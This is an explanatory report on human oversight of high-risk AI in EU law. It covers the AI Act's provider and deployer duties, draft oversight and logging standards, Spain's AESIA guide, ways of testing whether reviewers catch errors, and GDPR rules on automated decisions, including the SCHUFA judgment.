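An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as recruitment across eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

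According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a human check "has no effect on the classification" of a system, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends and the check does not change that purpose. A software company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a recruiter approve every result. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

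A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks by showing that a system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The amount of human involvement matters only because it may help show that the task is minor.

The European Commission's *Employment* page applies this to hiring. Software that schedules interviews or extracts information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt. Software that ranks candidates is high-risk even when recruiters can override the ranking, because they rely on it as a main input. In an example that resembles the rejected applicant's case, a background-check tool flags matters such as "unexplained employment gaps", and a caseworker is formally supposed to review each file. The Commission still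 treats the tool as high-risk because its output heavily influences who gets through.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act. The consultation ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were still a draft on 30 June. That day, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) advised employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

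*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) pointed out a weakness in the exemption before the draft appeared: the provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and no authority checks that decision before launch. A provider may sincerely believe that its tool only supports a human decision, while the people using it defer to it. The draft still leaves the first judgement to the provider but limits its discretion. For example, a company cannot split a ranking tool into several modules and claim the exemption for each, because the Commission would assess the combination.

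### What the provider has to build

The wording of Article 14, reproduced in *Article 14 Human Oversight*, has not changed since legislators adopted the Act. It has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A company that sells software for sorting thousands of applications can probably foresee that tired recruiters will approve rejections without reading them. No court has yet had to decide whether this counts as misuse in the legal sense.

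Paragraph 3 describes two kinds of safeguard, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build a safeguard into the system where technically feasible. For instance, the hiring software could hide an applicant's score until the recruiter has opened the CV. The provider can also identify a safeguard for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter re-read a sample of rejections every week. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The deployer's part of the work therefore starts with the provider's choice of safeguard.

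Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- *Understand and monitor it.* The recruiter should know what the software does badly, and be able to spot anomalies and unexpected results.
- *Remain aware of automation bias.* This matters particularly for systems that, like the hiring software, recommend decisions to people.
- *Interpret the output.* She should be able to tell what a score of 42 means and, where the tools exist, what produced it.
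- *Disregard or reverse it.* She should be able to put a low-scoring applicant through, or decide not to use the software for a particular vacancy.
- *Stop it.* She should have a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a safe halt.

All five items concern what the overseer is able to do. The paragraph does not require her to reverse a result or even look at one closely, so a system could meet every item while its users approve every result.

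Paragraph 5 comes closer to regulating the decision itself. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it separately. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their freedom. Article 26 partly makes up for this exemption when police search recorded footage, by prohibiting them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

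### What the deployer has to do

Most of the deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The first duty is to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that the deployer uses the system according to the provider's instructions.

The deployer must then assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. A recruiter who has the override button required by Article 14 may still lack the authority required by Article 26 if they have to justify each override to a manager with a hiring target. The Act sets no minimum time per decision or maximum caseload, because it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

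The deployer must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

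The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. These logs may have limited value as evidence. They show how long a recruiter spent on each application only if the provider chose to record it, and a rejected applicant may take longer than six months to suspect that anything was wrong.

A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. For the uses in Annex III, the deployer must also inform the people about whom it makes decisions, even when the system only assists with the decision. The chain would therefore have to inform applicants even if a recruiter made the final decision.

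### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company cannot count on remaining a deployer. Under Article 25, whose amended text is in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
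- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

The last of these could catch the supermarket chain by surprise. Suppose its head of personnel has staff rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the hiring software. If the chatbot's maker never intended it for hiring, the chain has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chain must then manage the system's risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it effectively, though it did not build the model and cannot inspect its inner workings.

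The Act eases this mismatch by requiring the original provider to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The chain would then have all of a provider's duties but very little of a provider's information. This result is defensible because the chain did control whether to ignore the warning. In practice, an employer in that position should not use the chatbot to rank people.

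Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot company also cannot rely on the exception if it forbids high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its advertising or examples. The European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes, including sales material. If that material presents the product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as intended, and the company would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

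Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The small software company therefore has a legal basis for seeking commitments it might not otherwise get from the firm behind its model, but it gains no bargaining power over the details. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary template terms.

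These rules depend on a company being able to identify its role. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of the harder cases, such as how much retraining counts as a substantial modification.

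### A CV-sorting tool from sale to rejection

In the ordinary case, the software company sells its CV-sorting tool under its own name and the chain uses it as sold. The companies' main duties would then be as follows.

| Stage | Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Manage risks; check the training data for bias; test accuracy; build in oversight controls; write the technical documentation and instructions; assess the tool against the Act and register it | None under Article 26 |
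| Before first use | Supply the instructions, including the tool's limits and the oversight measures the chain should take | Appoint recruiters with competence, training, authority and support; use the instructions in its data protection impact assessment; tell staff and their representatives if the tool will score internal applicants |
| In use | Collect and review information on how the tool performs | Follow the instructions; check the data it feeds in; tell applicants about the tool; monitor results; keep logs for at least six months |
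| When something goes wrong | Investigate, correct or withdraw the tool; report serious incidents | Tell the software company and the authority; suspend use if there is a risk; cooperate with the authority |

The software company assesses its own tool. Among Annex III systems, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric ones, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation later, but at the time of sale the chain relies mostly on the company's own assurance that the tool complies.

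The table has no column for the recruiter because these articles give her no duties. They require the chain to appoint someone suitable and support her, and if she approves a bad rejection in ninety seconds, the authority questions the chain. This gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her or her colleagues from blaming her.

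The software company should have found the penalty for the applicant's two-year gap before the sale, because it had to examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Women take more of these breaks than men do, so penalising career gaps could amount to indirect sex discrimination. If the company found the problem but could not remove it entirely, it might have written in the instructions that recruiters must read the full CV of anyone with a gap before rejecting them. The chain would then have to organise the work so that this happens, and it would be in breach if it gave recruiters so many applications that they could not do it.

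If the software company had instead never tested for career gaps, and the instructions did not mention them, both the chain and the recruiter could miss the pattern. The chain's duty to monitor is tied to the instructions, so it could follow them faithfully and still not notice. The failure would lie mainly with the software company, but the chain has records of everyone it rejected and could count how many had career gaps.

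The 2026 regulation makes some of that counting easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and subject to safeguards. Previously the Act gave that permission only to providers. The new provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

### What a breach can cost

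A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a handbook for deployers by the compliance firm Standard Intelligence. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two, so a supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

Providers face the same maximum penalty through Article 16, which sets out their obligations and is on the list of punishable breaches. According to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the first of these obligations is to make high-risk systems comply with the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 14 on human oversight. A provider therefore breaches Article 16 if nobody can effectively oversee its high-risk system.

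The 2026 regulation introduced fines for breaching the Article 25 duties to cooperate and to make written agreements, so a company that withholds the documentation a new provider needs can now be fined. It also lowered the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. For them the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a software company of that size with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. Member states set the detailed rules within these maximums and may also provide for warnings and other measures.

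The provider and the deployer may answer to different regulators. If one firm develops both a general-purpose model and the hiring tool built on it, the AI Office alone supervises that firm. A supermarket chain using the tool would still answer to its national authority, unless it belonged to the same corporate group. Each regulator would directly supervise only one of the companies and would depend on the other regulator for information about the second. The regulation requires them to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach by the provider can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

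### Who controls automation bias?

Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on the provider alone. As far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other psychological bias that could affect an overseer.

Their argument depends on what causes automation bias. Psychologists have linked it to the interface's design and how it presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of overseer. The provider can put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but it will do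 little for a recruiter who has to get through three hundred applications by the end of the day.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will consider the duty met once the manual tells recruiters that automation bias exists. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not achieve that. However, recruiters who learn to distrust the software too much may overrule good recommendations, which also harms applicants.

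The best reply is based on Article 26, and part of it comes from Laux and Ruschemeier. Under that article, overseers must have the necessary competence, training and support. If the legislators thought automation bias serious enough to name in the article on oversight, then competence to oversee plausibly includes knowing about it, and the deployer has to provide the training. "Support" can reasonably include enough time, since the wording doesn't limit it to technical help.

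The reply is stronger because Article 14 also lets the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. If the software company's instructions limited each recruiter to, say, forty applications per day, the chain would have to comply. This lets the provider address causes that it does not control, so the Act divides the work better than Article 14 alone suggests.

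It is less convincing as a prediction of what companies will do. A company that sells software by promising to save recruiters' time has little reason to write a limit that would cancel the saving. Without a limit, overseers have to rely on the words "necessary support", which an employer and a regulator may interpret very differently. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26, and a few sentences on workload there would help overseers more than another on-screen warning.

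Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad approval does not show that the recruiter was biased, since she might have read the CV and agreed with the software. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to have to rely on experts who examine working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions.

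Even with good records, people may disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 30 per cent and the men's is 40, a ratio of 75 per cent, so the result fails the provider's test. An employer might still think it fair, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold does not settle whether the result is discriminatory in law, because EU courts have judged discrimination more by context than by statistics. An investigator therefore cannot easily tell whether an overseer who accepts the result deferred to the software or made a defensible decision.

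Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Europe's standards bodies are still drafting their standard on oversight.

### Later dates and a lighter training duty

The missing standards are one reason the duties have not started. The 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities. Accounts give different dates for its adoption because the process had several steps. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

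The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The regulation also relaxed a duty that already applies. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures that "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones. The change does not affect Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems will still need competence and training. Until December 2027, however, Article 4 is the only part of the Act that requires the chain to teach its recruiters anything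 about the software.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time and that the Act's problems lie in its design. The standards are unfinished, and they are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may mean little in another. A provider who could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in 2027. She does approve of the new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images.

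AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticizes the same regulation from the opposite position. The campaign group and its partners see the delay as a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply, and would have preferred guidance, resources and enforcement. Both critics think the time should have gone into making the existing rules workable.

Raposo is largely right about human oversight. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so they still have a gap over workload and do not define "support". Her criticism is too broad for Article 25, which now has a more specific duty to hand over documents and disclose failure modes, with a fine for breaching it.

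The delay also has a lasting effect on older products. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the new start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so the software company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. The exemption also covers deployers, so the chain would have no Article 26 duties for that tool. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even for older systems. But the exemption gives suppliers to private employers a reason to leave old designs alone, even when a redesign would treat applicants with career gaps more fairly.

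## Written proof of oversight: Europe's draft standard and Spain's guide

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively, but software companies and inspectors need more specific criteria to check whether a system meets that requirement. Europe's standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, and Spain's AI agency has published a guide with worked examples. Both deal mostly with what companies should build and document, which is easier to inspect than whether the people overseeing a system are paying attention.

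### What a company gains by following a standard

A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard and recognised European bodies write it. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI brings together experts from industry, society and academia. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standard. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, puts a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

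From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" moves the burden of proof. Suppose an inspector doubts that recruiters can properly oversee the CV-sorting tool. The software company would normally have to show that they can, but if it has followed a referenced standard on oversight, the inspector has to prove otherwise. Companies can still choose to prove compliance in some other way.

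The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only EN 18286, on quality management, which covers a provider's internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. They adopted it on 12 July, and the Official Journal reference followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard changes little for human oversight, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says it "changes everything". It supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management, and a provider with excellent procedures could still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

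Some vendors follow ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate for it does not fill the gap, because the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the enquiry, the stage for outside comments. Comments are then held for the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry stays open to everyone. But if they use the shortcut for the oversight standard, a mistake that a trade union finds in the draft may be published and corrected only in a later version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission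 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed.

### The draft standard on oversight

The draft is called prEN 18229-3. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page, the German standards institute published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and offers the contents list for free. The list has only headings, which show which problems the drafters thought needed their own clauses, but not what a company should do about them.

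The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement on the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI, the British standards body. These organisations are mostly providers.

The clauses on oversight begin with risk. DIN lists headings on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe". The time available limits what an overseer can do. A recruiter might have days to stop a rejection letter, while a person watching a fast industrial machine might have less than a second. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

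The next heading is "Overload and conflict", followed by one on reviewing oversight assignments. The drafters put overload among the clauses on risk management, where a provider would have to deal with it while designing the product. That is better than leaving the recruiter's employer to discover the problem, although a heading does not set the maximum caseload that the Act lacks.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, such as re-reading a sample of rejections; alert-triggered intervention, such as responding to a warning that the software is rejecting an unusually high share of applicants with career gaps; and continuous monitoring, such as watching a dashboard.

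No category heading refers to approving each output before it takes effect, though many people imagine human oversight that way. The closest heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, covers technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications. Other headings in that part cover reviewers' independence and competence.

Several headings concern measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. They cover the conditions for doing so, "limitations on residual risk", and notifications. The residual risk clause could be the most important for dividing responsibility. A provider of recruitment software, for example, may be tempted to leave recruiters with whatever problems it found too hard to fix and tell them to check every score carefully. A firm limit on the risk that a provider can pass on would keep those problems with the provider, which can repair the software.

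The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so testing would be a real addition, though much depends on who runs the test and what counts as a pass.

The draft also separates four things an overseer might need to do: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, or bring the system to a safe state. The first three sound alike but need different controls. In the hiring case, disregarding a score could mean judging the applicant on her CV alone. Overriding could mean moving her from the "reject" list to the "interview" list. Reversing would apply after the rejection was sent, and would need a way to recall it and reopen the application. A safe stop would halt the sorting without losing the applications in the queue.

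### A family applies for aid in Spain

Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), issued a guide to human oversight without waiting for the standard. The guide, revised on 10 December 2025, grew out of a national pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It is not legally binding. AESIA invented the guide's two running examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, for teaching purposes.

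In the aid example, families apply for money, and the software predicts which of them are at risk of social exclusion and proposes an amount for each. A public official examines the applications one by one and sets the final amount. AESIA recommends this human-in-the-loop arrangement because the decision matters greatly to the family and does not have to be made within seconds. It advises against letting high-risk systems act first and having people correct them afterwards, since the harm may be hard to undo.

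AESIA wants the interface to show the official, alongside the number and in plain language, whether the awards comply with the aid policy, how often the predicted exclusion actually happened, and whether similar families got similar predictions. Technicians see the same information in technical form. The system must also be able to show a family why it received one amount and not another, or what would have to change for a refused application to succeed.

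In addition to the screen, AESIA describes a "governance model", which covers the people, procedures, risk assessments and training that surround the system. The provider runs one during development and supplies guidance, which the deployer adapts to its own organisation. In AESIA's insulin pump example, doctors validate each dose, and medical and technical staff handle alerts. An aid office applying the same model would need benefit managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, a procedure for disputed amounts, and training that ends in an assessment.

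AESIA's guide is inconsistent about who answers for a mistake. The introduction places final responsibility on the people responsible for the system at the provider and at the organisation that uses it. The passage on automation bias describes final responsibility as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". An official who reads the second passage could reasonably conclude that she will be blamed for a wrong amount, even though she didn't design the software or choose her caseload. The introduction fits the Act better, because Articles 14 and 26 put their duties on organisations.

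### Planting mistakes on purpose

AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the aid example, the software proposes a payment range that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official should spot this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and for training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because an official could miss a planted error in live use, and a family might then receive the wrong amount.

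The restriction is reasonable, but it weakens the test. An official in a training session knows that mistakes are likely and has no queue of waiting families, so she may catch every planted error there and still approve a similar one in her ordinary work. An office could get closer to normal conditions by mixing invented families into the ordinary queue and blocking any payment to them. That would go beyond AESIA's advice, and the office would have to make very sure that the block worked.

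The officials' results also need to be recorded. AESIA lists 32 documents that could help prove compliance, and assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. They include requirements documents, user manuals, the two governance models, an explanation of the chosen level of autonomy, and instructions for interrupting the system. The list includes manuals describing the forced-error function, but not the officials' results. An aid office could therefore assemble every document on the list without recording whether its staff had caught any planted errors.

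### What one review should leave behind

AESIA does ask for a record of individual decisions. The system should log both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. Showing that a human changed anything requires at least these two facts, but an investigator would want to know more. The table below gives an invented entry for the aid case. The proposal and decision rows follow AESIA's guide, and the other rows are additions.

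| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Aid model 3.2 | Whether a fault found later was already present |
| Information shown | Income, rent, household size | Whether the official could have noticed the problem |
| System's proposal | €300 a month, mainly because of declared income | What the official was asked to accept |
| Official's decision | €450 a month | Whether the review changed the result |
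| Reason | Income figure predates a job loss in March | Whether the official used her own judgement |
| Reviewer | Official 17, authorised to change amounts up to €600 | Whether she had the authority to disagree |
| Time and workload | Opened 14:02, decided 14:11, nineteenth file that day | Whether she had a realistic chance to check |
| Later outcome | Amount confirmed at the six-month review | Whether the decision was right |

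The entry is informative because the official disagreed with the software. If she had accepted €300, the log would look the same whether she had studied the file or clicked through it, and the nine minutes on screen would not prove that she had read it. One remedy is to have officials set an amount for a sample of families before they see the proposal. The office could then compare their unaided judgement with their usual decisions.

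The provider decides which fields this record contains, and the aid office, as deployer, decides whether officials have time to write a meaningful reason. The record is also a form of staff surveillance, so the office needs rules on who may read it.

A second European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, prEN 18229-1), covers logging and went out for comment in May. Its headings cover how to choose which events to log, how long to keep the logs, and how to protect both the logs and people's privacy. Some of the listed events would help deployers monitor a system, and others would indicate that someone may have substantially modified it, which can turn a deployer into a provider. The heading on people involved in review appears only in the part on remote biometric identification. The standard may therefore not require providers of hiring or aid software to record who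 checked a result, so a deployer that wants this information should ask for it before buying.

The draft also relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that both standards serve Article 12 of the Act, on record-keeping. Neither standard was final in June.

### Checking documents or testing people

An inspector visiting the aid office could go through a list of requirements or test whether the officials catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) set out the case for and against each approach in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper with no experiment of its own.

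With a checklist, an auditor might check whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor can finish this in an afternoon and compare one office with another. But the aid office could satisfy every item while its officials approve every proposal. Adding items does not solve this, because the list has no natural end. Langer and colleagues mention required skills and maximum lengths for oversight shifts as further candidates.

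A performance test would count how often officials working with the system over a set period detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct the result accurately. An office could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a proposal. These tests produce evidence about oversight itself, but they require people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over from aid decisions to hiring, or to the next version of the software. It is unclear how often to repeat the test as staff and systems change.

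The work needed for a test grows quickly as the test gets more precise. If officials catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their score is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to roughly 85 to 93 per cent. If the office planted no errors and the software made a mistake in one file out of twenty, officials would have to review about 4,000 files to meet 200 errors, and someone would need to know the right answer in every file. Planting errors greatly reduces the number of files needed, but it also makes errors more common than they are in real work.

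A test also needs an agreed right answer, which questions of fairness often lack, as the interview selection rates showed. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a performance test when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too weak, because it would miss the more worrying case of an office whose checklist is perfectly clear but whose officials never disagree with the software. A better trigger would be a pattern in the logs, such as an agreement rate close to 100 per cent, very short reviews, or many decisions overturned on appeal. None of these proves that oversight has failed, since the software may be good, but each is easy to compute and gives a reason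 to look closer.

Each party could test what it controls. A provider can test whether typical users understand its screens and notice errors under reasonable conditions. Only the deployer can test its own staff with their real caseload, and it should not be able to rely on the provider's result if it gives its staff half the time that users had in the provider's test.

### Questions for hiring software

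Italian researchers have tried to make the checklist more demanding for recruitment. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include the article on human oversight, into requirements with guiding questions for providers. They worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank. The questions are meant to make designers consider whether their system is adequate and to help them collect evidence as they work.

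Their test case resembles that of the software company in the hiring example. A provider builds a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model without training that model further. The tool extracts facts from the CV and the job description. It then either converts both into lists of numbers and scores the applicant by how similar the lists are, or gets a recommendation directly from a language model. The tool produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

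A two-year gap could hurt an applicant at several of these points. The first stage might miss the line explaining that she cared for her father. The conversion into numbers might place her CV further from the job description because of the missing years, or the language model might mark her down. In each case, the recruiter sees a low position on a list. Older tools that count matching keywords are easier to inspect, as Punzi and colleagues note, but they are poor at recognising when two differently worded CVs mean the same thing.

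The provider may not be able to find the cause either. Punzi and colleagues argue that companies building on someone else's model can lack the technical information they need to prove compliance, and that deployers and applicants then lack it too, which makes it hard for deployers to oversee the tool. A good set of questions exposes this problem early. If the software company cannot say how the model treats career gaps, it can press its supplier to explain under the written agreement that Article 25 requires, or run its own tests with pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap.

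There is no evidence yet that the questions improve oversight, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work. The questions are also for the provider to answer. A supermarket chain that receives a full set of good answers will know much more about the tool it is buying, but it will still have to find out whether its own recruiters ever disagree with the tool's output.

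## When a human review counts: automated decisions in EU, UK and Californian law

Whether reviewers ever disagree with a tool can also determine which legal duties apply. Adding a reviewer does not change a system's high-risk status under the EU AI Act, but data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California have rules on automated decisions that apply, or apply more strictly, when no person is really involved. An organisation can therefore avoid some duties by having an employee review each decision, as long as the employee does more than click a button. A review that counts is usually called meaningful human involvement, and it requires the reviewer to have the information, time and authority to change the result.

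Suppose a man asks his bank for an €8,000 loan to repair his roof. A credit agency gives him a low score because its records still show a debt that he paid off two years ago. The bank's software recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file, sees the score and the recommendation, and confirms the refusal 20 seconds later. The bank statements that show his repayments are two clicks away. His right to an explanation or a fresh decision depends partly on what the clerk did before confirming the refusal.

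### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The bank and the credit agency are both controllers.

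Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), reads it as a prohibition. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, it held that people don't have to invoke the right individually for it to apply. The bank could therefore be in breach even if the applicant never complained.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the clerk had weighed the application herself, the article would not normally cover the bank's refusal. It sets no minimum for her contribution, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts.

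### A credit score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

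The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so the second condition was met. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

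The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on such decisions, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not have that information. The judgment therefore puts a duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. The agency needs one of the three exceptions, and it must give people meaningful information about the logic behind their scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

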